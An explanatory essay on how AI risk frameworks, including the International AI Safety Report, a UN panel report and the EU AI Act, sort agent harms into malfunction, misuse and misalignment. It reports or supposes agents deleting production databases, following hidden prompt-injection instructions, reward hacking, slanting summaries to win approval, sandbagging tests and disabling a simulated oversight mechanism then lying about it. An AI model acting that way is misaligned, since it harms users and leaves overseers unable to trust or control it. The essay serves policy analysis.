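# How AI governance frameworks divide agent risk between malfunction and misalignment

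## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and why the cause matters to regulators

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with little human input. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent told to tidy a customer database can open it, write and run a script, check the result and run another script. The person who assigned the job may look only at the end.

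Governments, standards bodies and security specialists have written very different kinds of frameworks for AI risk. The EU AI Act is binding law, while the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary standard. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review without policy recommendations, written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts. Agentic security lists are practitioner guidance, such as the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which comes from a community of software security specialists.

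Agents strain all of these because they can cause harm sooner. If a system only produces text, a person has to read the text and act on it before anything goes wrong in the world. An agent takes the action itself, so a failure can do damage before anyone can step in, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Where several agents share a job, one agent's error can also pass into the next one's work. Speed adds to these risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI auditors, lists the danger that nobody can meaningfully review each decision of an agent working at machine pace.

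In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A deletion looks much the same to the people who lost their data, whatever caused it.

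### One deletion, three causes

A hypothetical company that rents out building equipment finds one Monday that its customer records are gone. The AI agent that maintains them merges duplicates, files contracts and corrects addresses, and it has permission to delete records as part of this work.

Perhaps an employee had asked the agent to remove some old test accounts, and the agent wrote a filter that matched every account in the database. That is a reliability failure, because the agent made an error but had no goal that conflicted with what people wanted. Harm that neither a person nor the agent sought is an accident. The Eticas taxonomy contains nearly the same case, in which an agent with deletion access reads too much into an instruction.

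Or perhaps a thief had been renting excavators under false names and wanted to erase the trail. The thief emailed an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to delete all customer records. The agent opened the invoice as part of its work and followed the instruction. Security specialists call it prompt injection when an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The harm is misuse, because a person deliberately used an AI system to cause it. Bengio and colleagues consider such attacks particularly hard to defend against, because the instructions arrive in outside material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

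Suppose instead that the developer had trained the agent on a score that rose as the number of faulty entries left in the records at the end of each week fell. An empty database would get the best possible score because it has no faulty entries. Over many rounds of training, the agent developed a tendency to delete whatever was hard to correct, and on Monday it deleted everything. This is misalignment, a propensity of an AI system to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The score didn't fully capture what the developer meant, a fault that researchers call goal misspecification. The agent's exploitation of that fault is called reward hacking.

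Real systems have shown milder versions of this. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. They also describe how an agent can become misaligned by drawing the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

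On that Monday the equipment company can still switch its agent off. Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system: the agent has, say, copied itself to other servers and locked the staff out. How far things must go before the term applies is a matter of dispute. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that the one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily imply that control is gone for good. They proposed three grades, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

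- *Deviation* covers harm that people can contain fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers maximally severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

The equipment company's bad Monday would be a deviation at most.

Loss of control is an outcome that can have more than one cause. Stix and colleagues think either misalignment or what they call a "pure malfunction" could cause it. A person might also deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, which Bengio and colleagues discuss separately from misalignment.

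### Four questions about the same loss

Anyone who writes a framework for such cases has to sort them, whether by what caused the harm, who intended it, how severe and reversible it is, or who is accountable for it. The equipment company's deletion falls into quite different groups depending on which criterion is used.

| | Faulty filter | Thief's invoice | Misleading score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
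| What caused the harm? | An error in a script | Planted text that the agent treated as an instruction | Training that rewarded empty records |
| Who intended it? | Nobody | The thief | No person; whether the agent did depends on the definition |
| How bad and reversible is it? | All records gone; recovery depends on backups | The same | The same, but likely to recur with every copy of the agent |
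| Who might answer for it? | The company that granted the right to delete, or the agent's developer | The thief, if anyone finds the thief; otherwise the company or the developer | The developer that chose the score, or the company that relied on the agent |

On the day of the incident, the damage looks nearly the same in all three cases. A reporting rule based only on the amount of data lost would therefore cover all of them or none. A rule based on intent would clearly cover the thief, but it would be hard to apply to the case involving the score, because nobody at the developer or the company wanted the records gone.

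Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, by asking what the system knew. In their scheme, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake causes harm without realising it. But they say in a footnote that they use a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias left over from training. On a narrower notion, the agent with the misleading score might count as merely mistaken. The classification therefore depends heavily on how knowing is defined, even before anyone tries to establish from the logs of a real incident what a system knew.

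Lists of agent risks often mix up sources, behaviours and harms. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, separates where a risk comes from, how it appears in the agent's behaviour, and what harm follows. It gives the example of a list that treats prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same type of risk, although prompt injection is a source and unauthorised access is a behaviour. Someone using such a list to count incidents could count the same incident twice.

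Responsibility is also hard to settle because so many parties contribute to the result. One firm trains the model, another builds an agent on it, the equipment company puts it to work and a cloud provider hosts the data. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of risks in how organisations manage the identities and access rights of AI systems, rates this spread of accountability across developers, deployers and operators as a critical risk in itself. When several agents are involved, it may not even be clear when and how the failure occurred. Lawmakers can get around the problem by naming the responsible party in advance, regardless of the cause.

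### Accident, misuse and structure

People working on AI policy were sorting risks by intent before today's agents existed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field". Accidents were harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, so the faulty filter and the misleading score would both have counted as accidents.

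Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the division draws attention to the last step before the harm. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective for situations in which changing the behaviour of one person or organisation would barely change the level of risk. If every equipment rental firm had dropped human approval of deletions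 because approval was slow and rivals had already dropped it, replacing one careless employee would not reduce the risk much.

Another complaint concerns negligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* took its author to mean that catastrophe might well come from negligent but unintended events, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, objected that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right about ordinary usage, and it means that calling an event an accident leaves open whether somebody was at fault, which a court would want to know.

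The DeepMind paper, co-authored by Dafoe, uses four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The main change from 2019 is that the accident category is split into mistakes and misalignment. In practice, the two are not always kept separate. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, uses all four terms but describes mistake and misalignment risks together, as cases where agents "take erroneous or unintended actions".

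### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Shah and colleagues divide risks according to which remedies work. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, they expect standard safety engineering to work about as well as it does for human mistakes. They list staged deployment, automatic checks on whether an action is safe, more capable systems, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The equipment company could run the agent's scripts on a copy of the database first and keep a backup from the night before. These measures suit mistakes because mistakes do not adapt to them. A faulty filter that matches every account will also do so in a test, if the test data resemble the real data.

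A backup doesn't protect against even a plain error if it is deleted along with the original. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the main database and the cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

A thief adapts to defenses. If the agent has learned to ignore white text in invoices, the thief will try a calendar entry next, so a good result on last month's attacks is weak evidence about next month's. To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues rely on security, monitoring and restrictions on who can use dangerous capabilities, but they have in mind a malicious user. The equipment company's users are innocent, so the company needs to limit the agent's own access. An agent that opens mail from strangers should not also be able to erase the customer database without someone's approval.

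A misaligned agent already has legitimate access, and its behaviour under test may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions. In another experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. These were laboratory settings, and the "at all costs" instruction encourages such behaviour, but the results are reason enough not to treat a clean test record as proof that an agent is aligned. Training against the behaviour can also backfire, because a model penalised for it may learn to evade the monitor instead.

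Access rules also have gaps. Suppose the equipment company requires human approval for every deletion. An agent that learned in training to reduce the number of faulty entries could overwrite them with blanks, which the software does not log as deletions. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue such goals. They then treat it as an untrusted insider anyway, with access controls and monitoring that should hold even if the training failed.

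Stix and colleagues argue that policymakers should focus on where people deploy an AI system, what it can access and what it has permission to do, because the capabilities and propensities behind loss of control are so poorly understood. The equipment company would have avoided the harm in all three versions of that Monday if its agent had lacked permission to alter or delete records in bulk. A regulator can require such limits without waiting for a diagnosis. The cause still matters when an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and when deciding how to respond to an incident. Correcting the script would address the faulty filter but not the misleading score, which would call for retraining the agent or withdrawing it everywhere it runs.

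The choice of causes also determines what a framework leaves out. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they consider only harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, which they think mistakes are much less likely to cause. Those mistakes might make up most of what a consumer protection authority handles. By contrast, the companion report on agent risk in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does not address the pursuit of misaligned goals "by agents functioning exactly as engineered". The agent with the misleading score fits that description, since its training worked and it did what the score rewarded. The International AI Safety Report would place the same agent under malfunctions.

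## The International AI Safety Report: errors and loss of control in one category

In one version of the Monday example, a faulty filter deleted the rental company's records. In another, the agent deleted them because its training had rewarded empty records. The International AI Safety Report would classify both as malfunctions. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into three categories. *Malicious use* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. *Malfunctions* occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. *Systemic risks* come from the wide adoption of AI, and the 2026 edition discusses its effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

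The International AI Safety Report identifies malicious use by a person's intent, malfunctions by the system's behaviour, and systemic risks by how widely people use the technology. One event can therefore belong to two categories, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive. They used the categories to organise evidence rather than as a legal test, so classifying a harm creates no legal duty. The report's terms are still influential, since experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text, and later international assessments cite it.

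### Failures of reliability

The first part of the malfunctions category concerns reliability, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. They list five kinds of failure, three of which can affect any AI system. A system hallucinates when it presents invented information as fact. For example, AI systems have put non-existent precedents into legal briefs and told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that did not exist. A system can also fail at basic reasoning, such as arithmetic or simple cause and effect. Finally, it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a change in background lighting can lead it to misclassify an image.

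The other two kinds, tool use and multi-agent failures, concern agents. The tool-use examples include an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, and agents whose short-term working memory failed. The multi-agent example is a group of agents that mismanaged a shared resource because what benefited each agent harmed the group. An ordinary error can also spread between agents. If a lead agent splits a literature review among other agents, a mistake in one part can end up in the final review. Agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistake, which would make them less able to catch each other's errors. Evidence of such failures in real deployments was still limited.

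The shared resource example is an odd fit in a list of reliability problems, because each agent did what its incentives favoured and the outcome could have occurred without anything breaking. Bengio and colleagues also mention unwanted collusion between agents, which is hard to see as a plain error, since their glossary describes collusion as secret cooperation towards shared goals, typically at the expense of others. Yet the list omits the case of a single agent that has learned to pursue the wrong thing, like the one that emptied the rental company's database.

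### Loss of control and its three conditions

The second part of the category is loss of control. The International AI Safety Report reserves this term for cases where control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Three conditions would have to hold at the same time for it to happen.

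**Capability.** The system must be able to undermine human control. The relevant abilities include planning and acting independently, deceiving people, predicting what they believe, persuading them, evading monitoring, and copying itself. Another is situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues define all of these by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so nobody has to decide whether the system has experiences. Shah and colleagues' scheme requires a harder judgement about whether a system knowingly caused harm.

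The system must also have a **propensity** to use these abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control. It might do so because someone built or instructed it to, or because it is misaligned.

Loss of control requires that people deploy the system where it can do damage. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to start new servers or copy its own model elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot has no such access. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards granting more access, because limiting it takes time and money.

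The rental company's misaligned agent only partly meets these conditions. It has a bad propensity and wide permissions over one database, but it has shown no ability to stop staff from switching it off.

### Where the line runs

The International AI Safety Report separates loss of control from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", which it discusses under reliability. This fits its definition of reliability, because a misaligned system does not function as its developer intended and is therefore unreliable.

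The line between the two parts therefore depends mainly on how severe the harm is and whether people can recover control, so the same cause can lead to either. If the agent with the misleading score deletes the records and the staff shut it down, that is a failure of reliability. It would be loss of control if a much more capable agent, with the same fault in its training, first copied itself to servers around the world and disabled the tools for finding it.

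An incident counts as loss of control only if control is hard to regain, though, even when the harm is permanent. If the rental company has no backup, its records are gone for good, but the staff still control the agent. A fatal error by a medical system would also count as a reliability failure, as long as the hospital could turn the system off.

Cause still plays some part in the classification. Bengio and colleagues add that the systems in their scenarios would use their capabilities in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. A bug that launched new copies of an agent faster than anyone could delete them might fit the headline definition, but it fits this description poorly. If a system does undermine oversight, however, why it does so doesn't affect the classification.

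One example in the discussion of loss of control shows how hard it can be to separate that category from reliability. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin them. Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot misaligned because it produced outputs that nobody intended. But sending threatening messages is far from escaping human control, and by their own definitions current behaviour of this kind belongs under reliability. They include it as a possible early sign of worse, though they say it is unclear whether it is one. The report therefore discusses conduct that looks purposeful but that people can still stop under loss of control, although its definitions place such conduct under reliability.

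Other researchers define loss of control more broadly. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) applies the term to autonomous agents that overstep their authority while doing a legitimate task that they could have finished within the rules. One case it cites is an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a company's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. It concludes that an agent on a long task must retain its prohibitions as reliably as its goal. This is useful advice, but Bengio and colleagues would mostly classify the problem as one of reliability. The EU's code of practice also defines loss of control more broadly than they do, since it does not require the loss to be permanent.

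### Harms that cross the categories

The International AI Safety Report includes under malfunctions the possibility that a person might direct an AI system to escape human control, though readers might expect to find it under malicious use. The report treats this as one of the ways a system could come to have a harmful propensity. The placement is partly reasonable because the report considers motives other than malice. Some people believe that less human control would be a good thing, and others have become attached to an AI system and want to free it from restrictions on ethical grounds. Someone who frees a chatbot out of affection doesn't fit well in the same category as a fraudster. But a saboteur does fit there, and a system that carries out a saboteur's instructions has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

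The International AI Safety Report covers prompt injection in two boxes, one in its discussion of reliability and the other, on attacks against AI systems, in its discussion of cyberattacks. Both placements make sense, because in a successful prompt injection the agent fails its user and the attacker succeeds. Someone counting incidents by category could therefore count the thief's invoice at the rental company once or twice.

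Tampering, in which someone interferes with a model during its development so that it later pursues a hidden objective, is even harder to classify. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues say nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice. They treat it as a cyberattack, yet the resulting model would act against its developer and users, which is how they define misalignment. An investigator who saw only the agent's behaviour might be unable to tell that a person was behind it.

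Finally, people could lose control without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines it because people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. The rental company would have a small version of the passive kind if its staff stopped checking the agent's work and, after some years, could still switch the agent off but could no longer keep the records without it.

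The malfunctions category covers only active loss of control. Scenarios similar to passive loss of control appear in part under systemic risks, where the evidence concerns individuals. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative to extend such findings to society as a whole, but they report the argument that weaker judgement could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. If that is right, passive loss of control makes active loss of control more likely, and it is a pity to separate them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps them together, in a range from accidental to intentional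 loss of control that includes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### Whether errors and loss of control belong together

The main argument for putting errors and loss of control in one category is that no human wants the harm, except when someone directs the system to cause it. Restrictions on who may use an AI system do little about faults that appear when honest customers use it. Errors and loss of control also share a cause, which is that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour their training will produce. A single category also lets an official record a malfunction on the day it happens, before anyone has worked out whether the agent made a mistake or had learned something it shouldn't have.

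The remedies for errors and for loss of control largely differ, which is a reason to put them in separate categories. Under reliability, Bengio and colleagues list connecting a model to a database from which it draws its answers, to reduce hallucinations, and training it on inputs chosen to make it fail, to make it sturdier. They also list testing an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. Under loss of control, they list examining a model's internal workings, having AI systems oversee other AI systems, and monitoring the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The lists overlap in places, above all in monitoring. But a sandbox trial works well for finding a faulty filter and much less well for finding misalignment in a model that can tell a test from real use, as leading models increasingly can.

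As AI improves, one of the two problems may also become less common while the other becomes more common. Newer models recall facts more accurately, but early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A regulator who tracked a single overall malfunction rate could see it fall while misalignment got worse.

Public bodies also have to decide which risks to fund. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on other risks, such as cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. An institute with a mandate for "malfunctions" could spend its whole budget on hallucinations and none on loss of control, and still claim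 to have covered the category.

The questions that Bengio and colleagues leave for policymakers differ in the same way. For reliability, they ask how to assign liability for harm caused by agents and how to give users accurate information about an agent's performance. For loss of control, they ask whether there should be rules on the access and permissions of AI systems, and how to prepare for a risk whose likelihood and timing nobody knows. The single category seems good enough for a first record of an incident, but it is too coarse for choosing what to do next.

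### What 2026 has overtaken

The evidence in the 2026 edition stops before December 2025, and several of its statements about agents are out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of two and a half hours. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, estimated that the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, two and a half hours would become about eight to twenty hours within a year. The statement that agents cannot work independently for long, which supported the view that loss of control was remote, needs new evidence.

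The assessment of hacking skills is also out of date. It matters for loss of control because a system trying to stay running might have to attack those trying to stop it. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors. They also said that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack in the real world, but that statement was about 2025 and should not reassure anyone now. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a model that started from publicly known flaws in Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, and wrote working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

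Bengio and colleagues had found behaviours relevant to loss of control mostly in rudimentary form and in laboratories. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported growing evidence of agents already violating their instructions. Most of these violations would still count as reliability failures under the 2026 scheme, because people can stop the agent. But they show that more cases now fall between a simple error and a lasting loss of control, the range the scheme covers in least detail.

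The broader judgement, that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control in the strict sense, has held up better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats it, but cites the International AI Safety Report as its source, so it adds little independent support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October 2026, is more useful. It finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components that a loss of control would need. It treats that result as a reason for more research, which seems fair, since weak plausibility does not show that a loss of control is impossible.

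### How the UN panel groups the same risks

The panel's Preliminary Report is a scientific assessment by 40 experts, with a first comprehensive report to follow in 2027 (UN, 2026). Like the International AI Safety Report, it creates no duties. It is organised by subject into seven domains, from the economy to child safety, so it has no category for malfunctions.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
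| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts | Malfunctions, under reliability | A limitation of how language models work |
| Deception by AI systems | Malfunctions, under loss of control | Alignment |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Alignment, and again under agents |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Manipulation and human autonomy | Alignment, and again under information |
| Bias | Outside the scope of the 2026 edition | Alignment, and again under human rights |
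| Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Reliability and cyberattacks | Security |

The panel says alignment concerns arise where AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this description, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The difference between the panel and the report therefore does not come from a different body of science.

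Sorting risks by divergence from human goals takes their cause into account again. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would class the rental company's misaligned agent as an alignment failure whether it emptied one database or escaped onto the internet. It would class the thief's invoice as a security problem, and a large one. Attackers who hid instructions in material read by widely used coding agents got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The grouping also treats misalignment as a present problem. The panel links sycophancy to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, none of which required a system that people could not switch off.

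The weakness of the International AI Safety Report's classification is that its alignment heading has no clear boundary. The panel does not define loss of control or say how lasting it must be, so a flattering chatbot and an uncontrollable agent appear on the same list. The heading also covers bias, which can come from unrepresentative data without anything resembling a goal. Invented facts diverge from what people want as plainly as bias does, yet the panel explains them separately. It says that a language model learns many ways to vary a sentence, and that most of these keep it fluent while far fewer keep it true. This is a good explanation of why models make things up, but it also describes a system doing what its training favoured and its users did not want, which is very close to what the panel elsewhere calls an alignment problem.

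## The EU AI Act: one set of rules for uses, another for the most capable models

Unlike the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, the EU AI Act creates legal duties, and it assigns them before anything goes wrong. Some of its rules depend on what an AI system is for, such as screening job applicants, and others on how capable the underlying model is. The same rules apply whether a harm comes from an error or from misalignment.

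The Act has no category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal guide for companies that build agents, calls this a deliberate choice. Legislators defined an AI system by what it does so they would not have to revise the law whenever engineers found a new way to build one. The definition clearly includes an agent that edits a database, because it covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and work out from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

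Most agents also contain a general-purpose AI model, which the Act regulates separately. The agent is the system that somebody builds around the model by adding instructions, tools and an interface. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. When the rental company lost its customer records, one firm might have been the provider of the model, another the provider of the agent, and the rental company the deployer, each with different duties.

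### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the rental company buys another agent to help it hire mechanics. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates, writes a summary of each for the workshop manager, and sends out invitations and rejections. It is a high-risk system because Annex III to the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, like some medical software. According to the European Commission, both classifications depend on the system's intended purpose, as they do in the EU's older product safety law.

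The provider has to classify the agent before selling it. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, the agent stays in the high-risk category even if the manager approves every decision, because a human check does not change what the agent is for. The provider also can't avoid this category by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent extracted facts from the applications, another scored them and a third sent the rejections, they would count as a single system.

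Three articles of the Act do most to determine how the provider must deal with failures.

**Article 9** requires the provider to manage risk by identifying and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers any predictable use outside the intended purpose, whether or not the user means harm. A manager who used the hiring agent to decide which current mechanics to dismiss would be misusing it in this sense.

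Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. The rental company, as deployer, must assign oversight to somebody with the competence and authority to do it.

**Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The agent must be accurate enough for its purpose, keep working despite errors and faults, and withstand attacks such as tampering with its training data.

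These articles work well for ordinary errors. If the agent cannot read applications laid out in two columns and drops them all, the provider can find the fault by testing different layouts before the sale. The articles focus even more on bias. An agent trained on the company's past hires, nearly all of them men, might mark women down. The Commission says providers must train and test high-risk systems on sufficiently representative data to keep such risks low. However, a private employer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act mainly requires of public bodies and firms providing public services.

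Accuracy is harder to define for an agent than for a system that reads X-rays. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes that an answer is either right or wrong. Its example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Ranking applicants for a mechanic's job raises the same problem, since two sensible managers could draw up different shortlists from the same applications.

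The articles also cover attacks, though perhaps not the ones that matter most to agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act names older types of attack, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model, but not prompt injection. An applicant could, for example, hide an instruction in white text telling the agent to put their application first. The omission seems a modest problem, because a hidden instruction is itself an input crafted to fool the model, and Article 15's list of attacks is not exhaustive. A bigger question is what the agent can do once fooled. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should enforce the limits on an agent's permissions outside the model. The mail server could then block an attempt to send all the applications to a stranger, whatever instructions the model had followed.

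Now suppose that the provider trained the agent on a score that rose each time a manager accepted its recommendation. The agent could have raised the score by picking good mechanics, but it learned to do so by leaving candidates' weaknesses out of its summaries. Articles 9, 14 and 15 still apply, because they address harm and make no exception for harm caused by misalignment. But the methods they rely on work much less well. The manager who is supposed to oversee the agent relies on summaries that the agent has learned to slant. If the provider measures accuracy by how often managers agree with the ranking, the agent will appear highly accurate.

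Robustness doesn't help much either. Gardhouse and Oueslati say the Act focuses narrowly on technical redundancy, and so misses objectives that shift gradually or failures that appear only after long use. A backup copy of the hiring agent would slant its summaries in the same way.

By the time the manager presses the stop button in the morning, the agent may have sent 300 rejections, and some of the best candidates may have accepted other jobs. Gardhouse and Oueslati say Article 14 treats halting a system as straightforward, although an agent that places orders or makes payments may have no safe state to return to. They also think the article relies too much on human attention and too little on technical tools such as automatic logs and the detection of unusual behaviour.

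The high-risk rules are still relevant to misalignment. Nannini and colleagues treat the possibility that an agent could learn in training to evade oversight as a problem a provider must solve to comply. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. On that reading, the provider could not lawfully sell such an agent even if nobody knew why it drifted. The agent with the slanted summaries might still meet the requirements, though, because its behaviour does not drift.

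Much depends on technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and how much it adapts during use. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati work at the same organisation, so their criticism is not independent of the report's.

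### Rules for the most capable models

The Act's other main set of rules applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. In EU law this term means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, whereas the International AI Safety Report uses it for the effects of wide adoption. A model is presumed to fall under these rules if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, to train it. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A model's autonomy and use of tools, which make it useful for agents, can be decisive in such a designation, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*.

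Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

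Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation*, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

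The risks involving weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern what people might do with a model. Manipulation could come from a person or from the model itself. Misalignment matters most for loss of control, which the code defines as "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, this one does not require that control be hard to regain. The word "reliably" broadens it further, since a model that usually obeys a shutdown command but sometimes ignores it would fit.

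A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. When the records disappeared, the rental company's staff could shut their agent down but had evidently not been able to direct it reliably. Even so, one company's lost records are far too small a harm to count. The tendency to delete difficult entries might count if it came from a model that thousands of companies used in their own agents.

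The code's list of possible origins of a loss of control includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed, but not plain error. However, the code defines loss of control by its result, so a software fault that made a widely used model impossible to shut down could still qualify.

### What providers must look for in a model

An appendix to the code lists ten propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that providers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. The list begins with "misalignment with human intent", "misalignment with human values" and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)". It also includes power-seeking, "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and what the code calls lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard to duties that the law would impose on a person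 in a similar position. Hallucination, discriminatory bias and a lack of reliability are on the list too. The code therefore groups errors with misalignment, as the International AI Safety Report does, but it treats them as possible causes of harm rather than as a category of harm.

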